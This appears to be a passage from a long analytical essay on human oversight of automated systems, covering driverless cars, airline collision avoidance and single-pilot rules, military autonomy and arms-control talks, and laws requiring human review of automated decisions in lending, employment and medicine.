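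A driver who has stopped watching the road also needs time to regain control. Waymo cites a Virginia Tech study in which drivers took five to eight seconds to do so safely, and a US government study in which some took up to 17. At 65 miles an hour, a car travels about 145 metres in five seconds and almost 500 in 17. Even then, the driver may not understand what is happening around her. The Drive's *Google axed autopilot feature after catching drivers sleeping behind the wheel* quotes John Krafcik, then Waymo's chief executive, calling the test results "pretty scary" because the drivers had "lost contextual awareness".

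Google considered ways to keep drivers alert, then decided to build a car that needed no driver. It also had a commercial reason, since people who cannot drive could use such a car, but outside evidence supports its concern about driver alertness. The Straits Times' *Why it’s hard for humans to have the final say over AI* describes an experiment at Volvo in which almost 30% of people let a semi-autonomous car crash into an object on the road. After a fatal crash in Florida in 2016, US investigators found that the design of Tesla's driver assistance had let the driver rely on it too much, Just Auto reports.

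Tesla and Waymo responded to the same human weakness in opposite ways. Tesla kept selling driver assistance. Its current system for private owners steers, brakes and changes lanes by itself, but the owner has to supervise it, and Tesla puts "Supervised" in the product's name. Waymo's taxis carry paying passengers in several American cities with nobody in the driving seat. Remote staff can help a car interpret a confusing scene, but the car does the driving.

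The best-known safety comparison for driverless cars uses insurance claims. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo's cars led to nine claims for property damage and two for injury, according to an analysis by the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo. Human drivers would have produced about 78 and 26 over the same distance in the same places. The insurer's records make this more credible than a company's own crash count, but Waymo's staff helped write the analysis. The analysis also covers too few miles to show much about deaths, since American drivers cause roughly one death per 80 million miles.

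A supervised system is harder to assess. If the driver brakes in time, the statistics omit the crash that the software would have caused, and if she doesn't, the company can say that she should have been watching. Her role is close to what Elish calls a moral crumple zone. A driverless taxi company has no driver to blame. General Motors' taxi company, Cruise, lost its California permits in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path. General Motors stopped funding the taxi service the following year. In the earlier calculation of when a review pays for itself, removing the driver raised the company's share of the loss.

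### A collision warning that pilots must obey

Airline pilots have worked with automation for longer than drivers have. An autopilot flies most of a typical journey while two pilots watch it, and air traffic controllers keep aircraft apart. If the controllers fail, the last protection is the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS). Two airliners flying towards each other approach at a combined speed of about 500 metres a second. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, sets common standards for TCAS, and national and regional regulators enforce them.

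TCAS sends radio signals to nearby aircraft, whose equipment replies with their altitude. It calculates the distance to each aircraft from the time the reply takes, then estimates when the two will be closest. It first warns the pilots about the other aircraft. If the danger continues, it instructs them to climb or descend, usually between 15 and 35 seconds before the closest point. When both aircraft carry TCAS, the two units coordinate so that one crew hears "climb" and the other "descend". In its basic form, TCAS is a recommendation tool, at level 4 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, because a pilot must move the controls to carry out the instruction.

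On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev with 69 people aboard, most of them children, and a Boeing cargo aircraft with two pilots were flying at the same height on crossing paths over southern Germany. One controller in Zurich was handling all the traffic while his colleague rested, and maintenance work had disabled the visual collision alert on his screen. He noticed the danger late, and 43 seconds before the collision he told the Tupolev to descend.

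Seven seconds after he began that instruction, TCAS told the Tupolev's crew to climb and the Boeing's crew to descend. The Boeing's pilots obeyed. The Tupolev's co-pilot pointed out that TCAS was telling them to climb, but the controller repeated his instruction, and the crew kept descending. The aircraft collided near the town of Überlingen, killing all 71 people on board.

German accident investigators blamed the late instruction from the ground and the Tupolev crew's decision to descend against the TCAS command. They also found that international rules, national rules and the airlines' manuals were incomplete and partly contradictory on what pilots should do when TCAS and a controller gave conflicting instructions. The crew knew about both instructions and had the power to act, but they had no clear rule on which to follow. The controller had no display of the TCAS command to the crew.

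A pilot who relies on her own judgement instead of following a TCAS command may make the system less safe, even if her reasoning is good. The manoeuvre to avoid a collision works only if the two aircraft move in opposite directions, and the crews have no time to discuss which way to go. If each chose up or down at random, they would choose the same direction half the time. In 2003 ICAO therefore made clear that pilots must follow a TCAS command even when a controller says the opposite, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. The pilot still flies the manoeuvre but has very little freedom to reject the command.

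Airbus went further with a function that makes the autopilot, if it is on, fly the manoeuvre that TCAS commands. European regulators certified it for the A380 in 2009, and Airbus later offered it on other models. Pilots can still disconnect the autopilot and take over. Airbus reasoned that startled pilots sometimes respond late, pull too hard or move the wrong way. The function moves the pilot from in the loop to on the loop for a task in which regulators had already removed most of the pilot's discretion.

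These changes shifted control to software without removing anyone from the cockpit. People had tested the system, coordinated it between aircraft and limited it to one kind of emergency.

### Why airliners still have two pilots

European rules require at least two pilots on large commercial aircraft. Airlines would save money by paying only one, and since 2021 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) had been studying whether it could allow this, according to AIN's *EASA pauses its single pilot operations research* (2025). EASA also studied "extended minimum crew operations", in which one pilot would fly the cruise alone while the other rested. In "single-pilot operations", one pilot would fly the whole journey. Any new arrangement had to be at least as safe as flying with two pilots.

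The result, published in 2025, was that equal safety "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated" with today's cockpits when one pilot flies the cruise alone. EASA lists five main problems:

- **Incapacitation.** Somebody or something has to notice that the only pilot at the controls has fallen ill.
- **Fatigue and drowsiness.** A lone pilot has nobody to keep her alert on a quiet night flight.
- **Sleep inertia.** The resting pilot may be groggy when an emergency wakes her.
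- **Cross-checks.** Pilots catch each other's mistakes, and a lone pilot loses that protection.
- **Physiological needs.** The pilot at the controls may have to leave her seat to use the toilet.

Most of these problems concern the remaining pilot's limits, which better flying software alone would not remove. The second pilot is also much harder to replace than a clerk who approves a computer's proposals, because she checks her colleague, shares the work and can land the aircraft alone.

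The finding does not prove that flying with one pilot is more dangerous. It means that those who want the change have not shown that it is equally safe, and the rule places the burden of proof on them. Suppose the second pilot costs an airline $150 for each hour of flight, and a crash costs $1 billion. These figures are invented, but they show how demanding the proof is. Removing her would lose money if it caused more than one extra crash in about 6.7 million hours:

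$1,000,000,000 ÷ $150 ≈ 6.7 million hours

Under a standard statistical rule, if no crash occurs in *N* hours, one can be 95% confident that the crash rate is below 3/*N*. An airline would therefore need about 20 million crash-free hours with a lone pilot to be that confident that this is as safe as flying with two, and it cannot legally fly them. Driverless cars were easier to test because minor road accidents are common, so 25 million miles were enough to show a clear difference in insurance claims.

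EASA plans to develop and test new cockpit technology first on flights with two pilots. It says a future "smart cockpit" that monitors the crew's alertness and reduces their workload could support new arrangements if experience proves its benefits. The agency told reporters that single-pilot flying was "not foreseeable in the next decade", according to AFM.aero's *European Regulator Rules Out Single-Pilot Airline Operations Amid Safety Concerns*. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, welcomed the findings but warned that the motives for cutting crews remained. Airbus said it believed pilots would "remain at the heart of operations". Dubois reports in *Single-Pilot Operations Run Out Of Steam In Europe* that the company's work on advanced automation may stay at the research stage for lack of regulatory support.

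Cost pressure has been too weak to remove the second pilot for several reasons. The minimum crew rule applies to every airline, so a careful airline loses no passengers to a cheaper rival with one pilot. In the prisoner's dilemma between two sellers, the rule acts as a penalty large enough to make switching unprofitable. Crashes are also public, independent investigators explain them, and pilots are organised well enough to oppose a change. A second pilot paid $150 an hour would cost each of 150 passengers only a dollar an hour.

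However, the two-pilot minimum may not be permanent. Airliners once also carried a radio operator, a navigator and a flight engineer. As equipment took over their work, regulators accepted smaller crews, and in 1981 a US presidential task force concluded that new jets could fly safely with two pilots, despite opposition from pilots' unions. Aviation is strong evidence that a regulator can resist cost pressure and keep a person whose work is hard to replace, but it gives less reason to expect that the regulator would keep her once a machine had been shown to do that work.

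### What the Pentagon requires of autonomous weapons

A military attack includes finding a target, deciding whether to strike it and guiding a weapon to it. The time available ranges from seconds, when missiles are approaching a ship, to weeks for a planned strike. Errors can kill civilians or a force's own soldiers, and often the people who suffer most have no influence over the army that chose the weapon. Governments accept the law of war, but each writes its own rules on autonomy, and no higher authority can reliably enforce common rules.

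The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment", but it does not require a person to approve each attack. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator after someone activates it, and it permits such weapons under certain conditions.

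The classification depends mainly on who selects the target:

| Example | Class under the directive | Special senior review |
|---|---|---|
| Software ranks possible targets and an operator picks one | Semi-autonomous | No |
| A missile homes in on a tank that an operator picked | Semi-autonomous | No |
| A crewed ship's gun shoots down a wave of missiles while a sailor can stop it | Operator-supervised autonomous | No |
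| A drone searches an area and attacks any tank of a chosen model | Autonomous | Yes |

Where the directive requires a senior review, three top officials must approve the weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before the armed forces use it. They check, among other things, that testing has been realistic, that trained operators can understand the controls, and that the weapon will stay within the time and area its commander intended. If the weapon cannot stay within those limits, it must end the attack or request more input from an operator. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review for "urgent military need". The directive does not cover cyber weapons or mines.

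This oversight can be serious, but it covers only the type of weapon and the decision to launch it. A commander who sends out the drone in the last row chooses the area, the time and the model of tank. Nobody has to look at the particular tank before the drone hits it, or check whether a family is sheltering beside it. The weapon may comply fully with the directive even though no human is in the loop when it strikes.

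"Appropriate" also has no fixed meaning. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Pentagon for missing a chance to clarify the wording it had used since 2012. CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, pointed out that the phrase was central to the US position at the United Nations and that dropping it would have been very significant. A flexible phrase lets the same policy cover a missile defence system with seconds to act and a strike that officers plan for a week, but it gives critics little basis for holding a commander to account. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues that nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

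US plans moved towards more autonomy in 2026. In April the military approved a revised targeting doctrine that describes a future move from systems in which a person starts each action to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, adds that, according to the doctrine, the speed of war and adversaries' advances may require "completely autonomous systems". A Pentagon official responded that a human was always in the loop for critical decisions and that the department's AI did not select or strike targets by itself. Both statements can be true, because the official described current practice and the doctrine's chapter is about the future. In June the White House gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomy in weapons, according to Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel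 más amplio para la IA*, a Spanish version of the story.

On 30 September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to prepare an Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027. The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* explains that the command was still a proposal, but the office preparing it could already coordinate spending on autonomy. In December, Vincent's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026) reported that an internal memo had since set near-term deadlines.

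A person can also remain in the loop with too little time to judge, so the time spent on each target matters as much as the person's presence. The Straits Times notes that AI can greatly increase the number of possible targets and cut the time between finding and striking one from hours to minutes or seconds. The US military struck more than 1,000 targets in Iran on the first day of the 2026 war, according to Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici”. Rusia a blocat la ONU tratatul*, which summarises a report in The Guardian. That averages at least one every 86 seconds. Many officers can share such work, and planners may have chosen many of the targets beforehand, so the figure doesn't prove that anyone's review was careless.

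### When jamming cuts the operator off

In Ukraine, the pressure to automate comes partly from radio jamming. The pilot of a small attack drone watches video from its camera and steers it by radio. The defender transmits noise on the same frequencies to drown out the signal. Jammers are often near the likely target, and a drone descending towards the ground may also lose its line of sight to the pilot, so the link is most likely to fail in the last few hundred metres, when the pilot most needs it.

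The pilot picks out a vehicle on the screen while the link still works, and software then steers the drone into it by following the vehicle's image, even if the link breaks. Suppose jamming cuts off 60 of every 100 drones just before impact. An army that requires human steering to the end will lose most of those 60 attacks, while an army with this software can complete many of them. Even an operator as fast as the software would be useless here because her commands cannot reach the drone, so this reason for removing people differs from Gwern's, which is that they are slow.

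Under the US directive, this kind of guidance is semi-autonomous because a person selected the target. The pilot can no longer call off the attack if a civilian walks into view, but the same is true of a shell after it leaves the gun. Jamming that starts before the pilot sees the target matters more, because the drone then either fails or selects a target itself, which would make it autonomous by the directive's definition. Software that can recognise a tank well enough to follow it is part of what the drone would need to choose one.

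Drones can overcome jamming through autonomy or through a cable that keeps the pilot in control. Both Russia and Ukraine use drones that unwind a thin optical fibre behind them, which carries video and commands without radio. The cable adds weight, limits range and can snag, but jammers cannot block its signal.

### A supplier that set limits

Anthropic supplied its Claude models to the Pentagon under terms that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use the models for any lawful purpose and said that a private company should not decide how the military operates. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to remove the restrictions. Its chief executive, Amodei, argued that current AI was not reliable enough for weapons that choose and attack targets without a person, though he accepted that such weapons might one day be needed for defence.

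President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk, which threatened its business with other military contractors. Anthropic challenged this in court. Within days of the refusal, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply the Pentagon.

The dispute resembles the market for advisory products, except that this buyer can punish a seller as well as leave it. Anthropic showed that a company may accept a large loss to keep a limit. But the limit covered only its own models, and a customer with several suppliers can look for another. The Pentagon also has a serious argument, since elected governments usually decide how armies fight and companies don't answer to voters. If a government wants the freedom to use autonomous weapons, a supplier's contract is a weak way to settle whether it should have it.

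### Nuclear weapons

Governments have gone further in promising human control over nuclear weapons. Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in Lima in November 2024 the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The US had already committed in its 2022 nuclear policy to keeping a person in the loop for actions critical to starting or ending their use.

A false alarm in 1983 shows the value of having a human in the loop. A Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, had only minutes to respond. He reasoned that a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, and reported a malfunction. He was right. The satellites had registered sunlight on clouds as launches. Petrov met the conditions for effective oversight unusually well, since he knew something the system didn't take into account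 and had time to act on it.

Nuclear restraint is also easier for rivals to sustain because neither side has to give up a useful advantage. A country with missiles on submarines can survive a first strike and retaliate later, so it gains little by letting software launch immediately, and a mistaken launch could lead to its own destruction. However, the Lima statement has no means of verification. It also does not cover AI that analyses warnings or recommends a response, so a president could still personally order a launch on the advice of a system she had no time to question.

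### The talks in Geneva

Negotiators have had much less success with conventional weapons. They meet under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose 128 member states decide by consensus. UN Secretary-General António Guterres wanted a binding agreement on autonomous weapons by the end of 2026. By September, US and Russian opposition had put an agreement in doubt, according to *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (Le Poidevin, 2026).

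Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiations on binding rules at the convention's review conference in November. About 100 countries supported binding rules, while the US, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which relays a Reuters report. The month before, 163 states had backed negotiations in a committee of the UN General Assembly, where a majority is enough, whereas one country could block them in Geneva.

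States agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" on autonomous weapons after Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate". Magnus Løvold, a treaty campaigner who followed the talks, describes this compromise in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). It settled neither the instrument's content nor its legal status. States have two years to develop the instrument, and a group of government experts will also recommend whether it should be binding (*UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty*, 2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a "significant achievement" because a binding instrument remained possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross called it a missed opportunity. In the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026), Brazil's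 ambassador said technology was moving faster than diplomacy.

Ukraine and China were among the countries that supported a new protocol or were open to one, Antena 3 reports, while Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey preferred a non-binding agreement, so countries did not split simply by whether they use autonomous weapons. The US said that Trump and Xi had discussed human control of these weapons that same week. States that want a treaty could also negotiate one outside the consensus forum, as states did to ban cluster munitions in 2008. They could then agree on strong rules quickly, but probably without the countries that object most.

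Even a treaty would be difficult to enforce. A drone that waits for an operator's approval and one that attacks without it can look identical, and a software change may turn one into the other. Inspectors can count missiles more easily than they can check a setting that an army could change after they leave.

### Comparing the outcomes

The table separates nuclear weapons from other weapons because the outcomes differ.

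| Field | Time for the decision | Who suffers from errors | Who can bind all competitors | Cost of keeping the person | Outcome by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | Seconds | Driver, passengers and other road users | National and state governments | A driver's pay or attention on every trip | Supervised cars and driverless taxis both operate |
| Aviation | Seconds in a collision warning, longer in most flying | Crew, passengers and people below | Regulators using common international standards | A second pilot's pay, the same for every airline | Two pilots stay, though software may fly the emergency manoeuvre |
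| Conventional weapons | Seconds to weeks | Civilians and soldiers on either side | Nobody reliably | Missed attacks when links fail or time is short | People still select most targets, with autonomy growing |
| Nuclear weapons | Minutes or longer | Potentially everyone, including the side that launches | Nobody reliably | Little, if a country can retaliate later | Leaders promise to keep the decision |

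The outcomes most closely match how much a competitor gains by removing the person. An airline gains nothing from a plan that its regulator forbids, and a nuclear power gains little from an automatic launch. But an army whose drones get through the jamming gains a great deal, and nobody can reliably penalise it. Neither available time nor personal danger explains the outcomes by itself. Pilots remain in the cockpit even though a TCAS warning gives them less time than a nuclear alarm gives a president, and Google's employees were as exposed to a crash as any pilot.

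What the person contributes also helps to explain why regulators with real power over both fields allowed driverless taxis but kept the second pilot. Two pilots check each other and share the work, while a driver who only watches a capable car soon contributes little.

These three fields were chosen because they are well documented, so they cannot prove a general rule. Aviation combines strict regulation, rare but terrible accidents and well-organised pilots, and we cannot tell from this case which of these factors matters most. Passenger lifts also have strict safety rules, yet their operators have almost entirely disappeared.

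## Laws that require a person to decide

Checking that a person made a decision is harder than checking that an airliner has two pilots, because an employee who weighed the evidence and one who clicked through a program's proposals leave the same signature. Lawmakers have tried several ways to tell these cases apart, and firms have reason to respond differently to each approach.

Most of these laws protect individuals in decisions about loans, jobs or medical treatment. They would usually not cover the clerk's payments to a supplier.

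### Decisions "based solely" on software

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects. A firm may still automate such a decision if a contract requires it, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. If the firm relies on a contract or consent, the person has the right to have a human review the case, to give their own view and to contest the result.

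Suppose a lender's software refuses 1,000 loan applications a day. The lender can rely on one of the exceptions and pay staff to hear appeals, or it can have an employee confirm each refusal and argue that the decisions are no longer "solely" automated. At ten seconds each, the confirmations would take less than three hours a day. In guidelines finalised in 2018, European data protection authorities rejected such token gestures and required a reviewer with the authority and competence to change the decision. But a regulator has to find out how the employee reviews the refusals before it can object.

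The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) made this tactic riskier in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). A lender had refused a loan to an applicant, OQ, after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave the lender negative information. SCHUFA told OQ the credit score but not how it had weighted the data, and said that it only informed lenders, who made the decisions. The CJEU held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. According to Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*, the deciding factor was that a low score led to refusal "in almost all cases", even if bank staff were involved.

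A recommendation tool can therefore count in law as making a decision even if it can't carry that decision out. Matheson's *CJEU Delivers Important Decision on Automated Decision-making Under the GDPR* points out that the duty to comply falls on the agency that produces the score. This matters to applicants because a lender can't explain a calculation it has never seen. The duty also gives SCHUFA a reason to want lenders to consider other evidence, such as income, although it doesn't control what they do. Michalsons explains that the judges left a German court to decide whether a national exemption applied.

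Under the ruling, what happens to applicants matters as well as who signs the refusal, which makes it harder to comply by appointing a nominal reviewer. But the ruling sets no percentage for "strongly", and a high rate of agreement with the score is ambiguous. A bank that investigates every applicant and usually reaches the same answer as an accurate score would have about the same rate as a bank that copies the score.

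In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as a list of cases in which firms may automate decisions. The proposal would also have let a firm treat automation as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made the decision. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected to giving up the existing prohibition with its limited exceptions. The Council, where national governments negotiate EU laws, then circulated a compromise draft, and EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that it appeared to drop the changes to Article 22. The Council was still revising its text in late May 2026, and the European Parliament also has to agree before the article can change.

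### Oversight under the AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act applies to "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, education and lending. Developers must design these systems so that they can be "effectively overseen by natural persons" while in use. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the article names explicitly. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

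Article 14 comes close to the conditions for effective oversight, but it doesn't generally require a person to approve an action before the system takes it. A person on the loop with a working stop button can be enough. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a watch list, where two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Article 14 also doesn't set a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch, so a developer could satisfy much of it with good controls and instructions without anyone testing them on tired staff.

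Article 6 of the act exempts a system in a high-risk field from the high-risk duties if it performs only a narrow or preparatory task and doesn't materially influence the decision. Software that sorts job applications by date might qualify, but software that scores the applicants would not, because the exemption excludes systems that profile people.

No one yet knows how well these duties work. The Parliament and the Council provisionally agreed in May 2026 to change when the duties apply, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament and Council of the EU reached provisional agreement*. The amendment postponed them from August 2026 to December 2027 for systems used in fields such as hiring and credit, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Until the duties apply, a company that invests in good oversight may be competing with companies that have put it off.

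### What counts as "meaningful" involvement

The United Kingdom has replaced its version of Article 22. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". DAC Beachcroft notes that anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision relied on profiling. The involvement of the lender's employee, who has ten seconds for each refusal, would probably not count as meaningful.

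However, failing the test now matters less to the lender, because the act lets firms make solely automated decisions on more legal grounds than before, with stricter rules for sensitive data such as health records. Firms must tell people about significant decisions and let them contest the result or obtain human intervention. A lender therefore has less need to pretend that somebody reviewed each refusal, because it can automate openly and handle the complaints. This removes some nominal reviewers, but it also means that a person considers a refusal only after the applicant complains, which applicants are unlikely to do if they don't suspect an error.

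"Meaningful" is also open to interpretation. Kennedys' *The UK DUA Act's Reform Pillars* advises firms to watch for further legislation defining it. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report from a London public-sector technology body and a law firm, says review should be timely and competent as well as meaningful.

California's privacy regulations are more specific. They cover technology used to "replace human decisionmaking or substantially replace human decisionmaking", which means using its output without human involvement. According to Faegre Drinker (2025), human involvement counts only if the reviewer knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision.

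If the human reviewer meets these conditions, the business avoids duties that include letting people opt out of the automated process. This gives the business a reason to train her and give her real authority, which is more than the word "solely" achieves. But the business can document her training and authority more easily than her attention. The conditions don't set how much time she gets for each case, and a manager who rewards speed could defeat most of their purpose.

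### Firing a worker in California

On 30 September 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed a law on automated decisions to discipline or dismiss workers. National Law Review's *California’s ‘No Robo Bosses Act’* explains that from July 2027 an employer may not "rely solely" on software for such a decision. If the employer "primarily relies" on the software's output, a person must corroborate the decision. The employer can't use an output that this person finds misleading or cannot corroborate, and it must tell the worker that it relied mainly on software.

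Suppose a warehouse program gives a packer a low productivity score because her scanner failed to record half her parcels. A reviewer who asks her supervisor or looks at the parcels could find the fault. But the law also lets the reviewer rely on the data behind the score, and the scanner's log is missing the same parcels, so checking it would make the score look correct. An earlier draft of the law, which the California Legislature analysed, required "an independent investigation". That would have protected the packer better but cost the employer more.

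The law doesn't define "primarily relies" either. An employer could claim that the manager relied mainly on his own impression and that the score only supported it. But in a lawsuit, the manager might have to explain what else he looked at, which gives a careful employer a reason to collect evidence beforehand.

Newsom had vetoed a broader bill in 2025. Elletson (2025) reports in *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions* that he objected to its imposing notices on businesses using "even the most innocuous tools". National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* says the vetoed bill would also have covered hiring, promotions and independent contractors. The new law leaves all of these out.

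### The American exemption for medical advice

US medical law gives sellers a commercial reason to leave the decision with a doctor. Since 2016 it has exempted some software from regulation as a medical device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance from the US regulator of drugs and medical devices, explains the four conditions:

- The software doesn't analyse medical images or signals.
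- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's records.
- It supports a health professional or gives her recommendations.
- It enables her to "independently review the basis" for them, so that she need not rely primarily on the software.

A seller that meets these conditions avoids the cost and delay of device regulation, but a product that makes the treatment decision itself doesn't qualify. Lawyers at Katten therefore advise developers who want the exemption to invest in labels and screens that support independent clinical judgement. This incentive works even if inspectors don't catch violations, because sellers of advisory products get to market sooner.

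In January 2026, the FDA relaxed its 2022 guidance, which had favoured software that offered several options. The agency now says it won't enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate, provided the software meets the other conditions, according to ArentFox Schiff's *FDA Issues Updated Guidance on Low-Risk General Wellness Devices*. On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, this is a move from level 3, a short list, to level 4, one suggestion. The National Law Review reports that the agency will also consider time pressure and the degree of automation when it judges whether a clinician can really review the basis for a recommendation.

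The exemption depends on whether the software is intended to let doctors review its advice, whether or not they actually do. A seller can display sound evidence beside each recommendation and keep its exemption even if busy doctors never read that evidence. The rule therefore does more to keep advisory products on sale than to ensure that anyone reviews the advice well.

Another of California's 2026 laws is stricter and bars hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgement, according to PYMNTS's *AI Can’t Fire You in California Without a Human*. Utah has moved in the opposite direction.

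### Utah's prescription trial

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can suspend state rules for companies that want to test AI products. Under an agreement with the office, Doctronic uses AI to renew existing prescriptions for about 190 common drugs, at $4 each. The system asks the patient questions, checks the prescription history and passes uncertain cases to a doctor. *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that state and federal laws don't allow software to handle prescriptions, but that Utah waived its requirements and the FDA signalled that it would not intervene.

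The trial is designed to remove human approval in stages. The plan at launch was for doctors to check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before they went to a pharmacy, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*. The system would then send renewals by itself, and doctors would review a sample later. This would change the product from a recommendation tool to an autonomous agent.

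In April 2026 a majority of Utah's medical licensing board, which had not been consulted, asked the state to suspend the trial. KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* (2026) reports that the chair said he feared nothing would happen "until we have some deaths". The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) refused, saying that a licensed doctor was still reviewing every refill. That was a fair answer about the patients in the trial at the time, but it did not address the board's worry about later stages, when doctors would no longer review every refill.

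Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives results from the first five months as percentages. For every 1,000 requests, they would work out roughly as follows:

| | Requests |
|---|---|
| System recommended renewal | 720 |
| First doctor agreed | 655 |
| Only a second doctor agreed | 43 |
| Neither doctor agreed | 22 |
| System declined and passed the case to a doctor | 280 |
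| Doctor thought this was right | 193 |
| Doctor thought it was too cautious | 87 |

The doctors did not approve everything, but they worked for Doctronic, and the sample was small. According to Fierce Healthcare, a second doctor reviewed only the cases where the first had asked for more information, so the second opinion could raise the agreement rate but not lower it. The state has begun an independent review.

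The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status report from about three months into the trial, recorded no serious safety incidents. Outside testers had found weaknesses that a user could deliberately exploit, and the office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits. After seven months, doctors were still approving every renewal. The state later dropped two drugs from the list.

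A related trial shows how a test can be poorly chosen. According to the Utah Office of AI Policy, the company Legion may reduce human review of its renewals once doctors agree with its system on more than 98% of 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000. Doctronic's results would fall short of 98% even with the second doctor's approvals included, though the two companies may count agreement differently.

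Suppose a system makes a mistake in three of every 100 renewals. If doctors catch all three, they agree with the system 97% of the time, and it fails the 98% test. If they catch only one, they agree 99% of the time and it passes, so less careful review lets the company stop using doctors sooner. The first sample is also small. Even if careful doctors found no errors in 250 renewals, the statistical rule that applied to the lone pilots would show only that the error rate was probably below 1.2%.

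In October 2026 Utah let another company, Nolla Health, use AI to write new prescriptions for eight topical acne treatments. A physician reviews prescriptions for the first 100 patients beforehand and for the next 400 afterwards, then at least 10% of prescriptions each month. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) reports that each prescription still carries a clinician's name, although no person writes it. For most later patients, that clinician will never have seen the case. But Nolla met the licensing board before the trial began, and a physician chosen by the board will oversee the reviews. That physician has less reason than a company's own doctors to overlook disagreements.

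### Ben Green's objection

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee the algorithms governments use. Some restricted solely automated decisions, some preserved an official's discretion to overrule the software, and some required human input to be meaningful. Green argued that all of them rest on a false assumption, because the evidence suggests that people can't reliably do the oversight expected of them.

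He thought this made the policies harmful as well as ineffective. If a benefits agency wants to use an unreliable program to detect fraud, promising that an official will check each case makes the program easier to approve. The official misses many of the errors, and the agency and its supplier can then blame her for them. Without that promise, somebody might have asked whether the agency should use the program at all.

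Utah's reply to its medical board partly fits this description, since the state defended a disputed system by pointing to the doctors who checked it. But those doctors questioned roughly one in eleven recommended renewals, so their review at that stage was more than a formality. Green's criticism would apply more strongly to a trial that kept a clinician's name on prescriptions after the clinician had stopped reviewing them.

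One reply to Green is that lawmakers can demand proof that reviewers change outcomes. Green himself proposes something similar. Agencies would have to justify using an algorithm at all and provide evidence that the planned oversight works, then get public approval for both before adopting the system. As with EASA's rule on pilots, the burden of proof would fall on those who want the change.

It is hard to choose a test of whether reviewers really decide. The share of wrong decisions they catch is a better measure than the share of all decisions they overrule, because reviewers required to overrule 5% of decisions could meet the quota by reversing good ones. A lender could mix refusals known to be wrong into the ordinary workload and report how many its staff reversed. If the rate was too low, a regulator could treat the lender's decisions as solely automated. The planted cases would have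 to resemble real mistakes, and somebody other than the lender should probably choose them. None of the laws described here requires such a test.

Demanding proof could also end human approval in some jobs. A regulator looking only at the catch rate would have chosen the automated check over the human testers in Anthropic's experiment. People who want a human decision for other reasons, such as having someone accountable for a dismissal, would have to defend those reasons separately.

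### Which rules protect advisory products

A law can make advisory products stable if every competitor would lose more than it gained by selling or using autonomous systems. Several of these rules achieve either this stability or useful human review, but not both.

| Rule | Cheapest way for a firm to respond | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22, read literally | Have somebody confirm each decision | Advisory in form, with a nominal reviewer |
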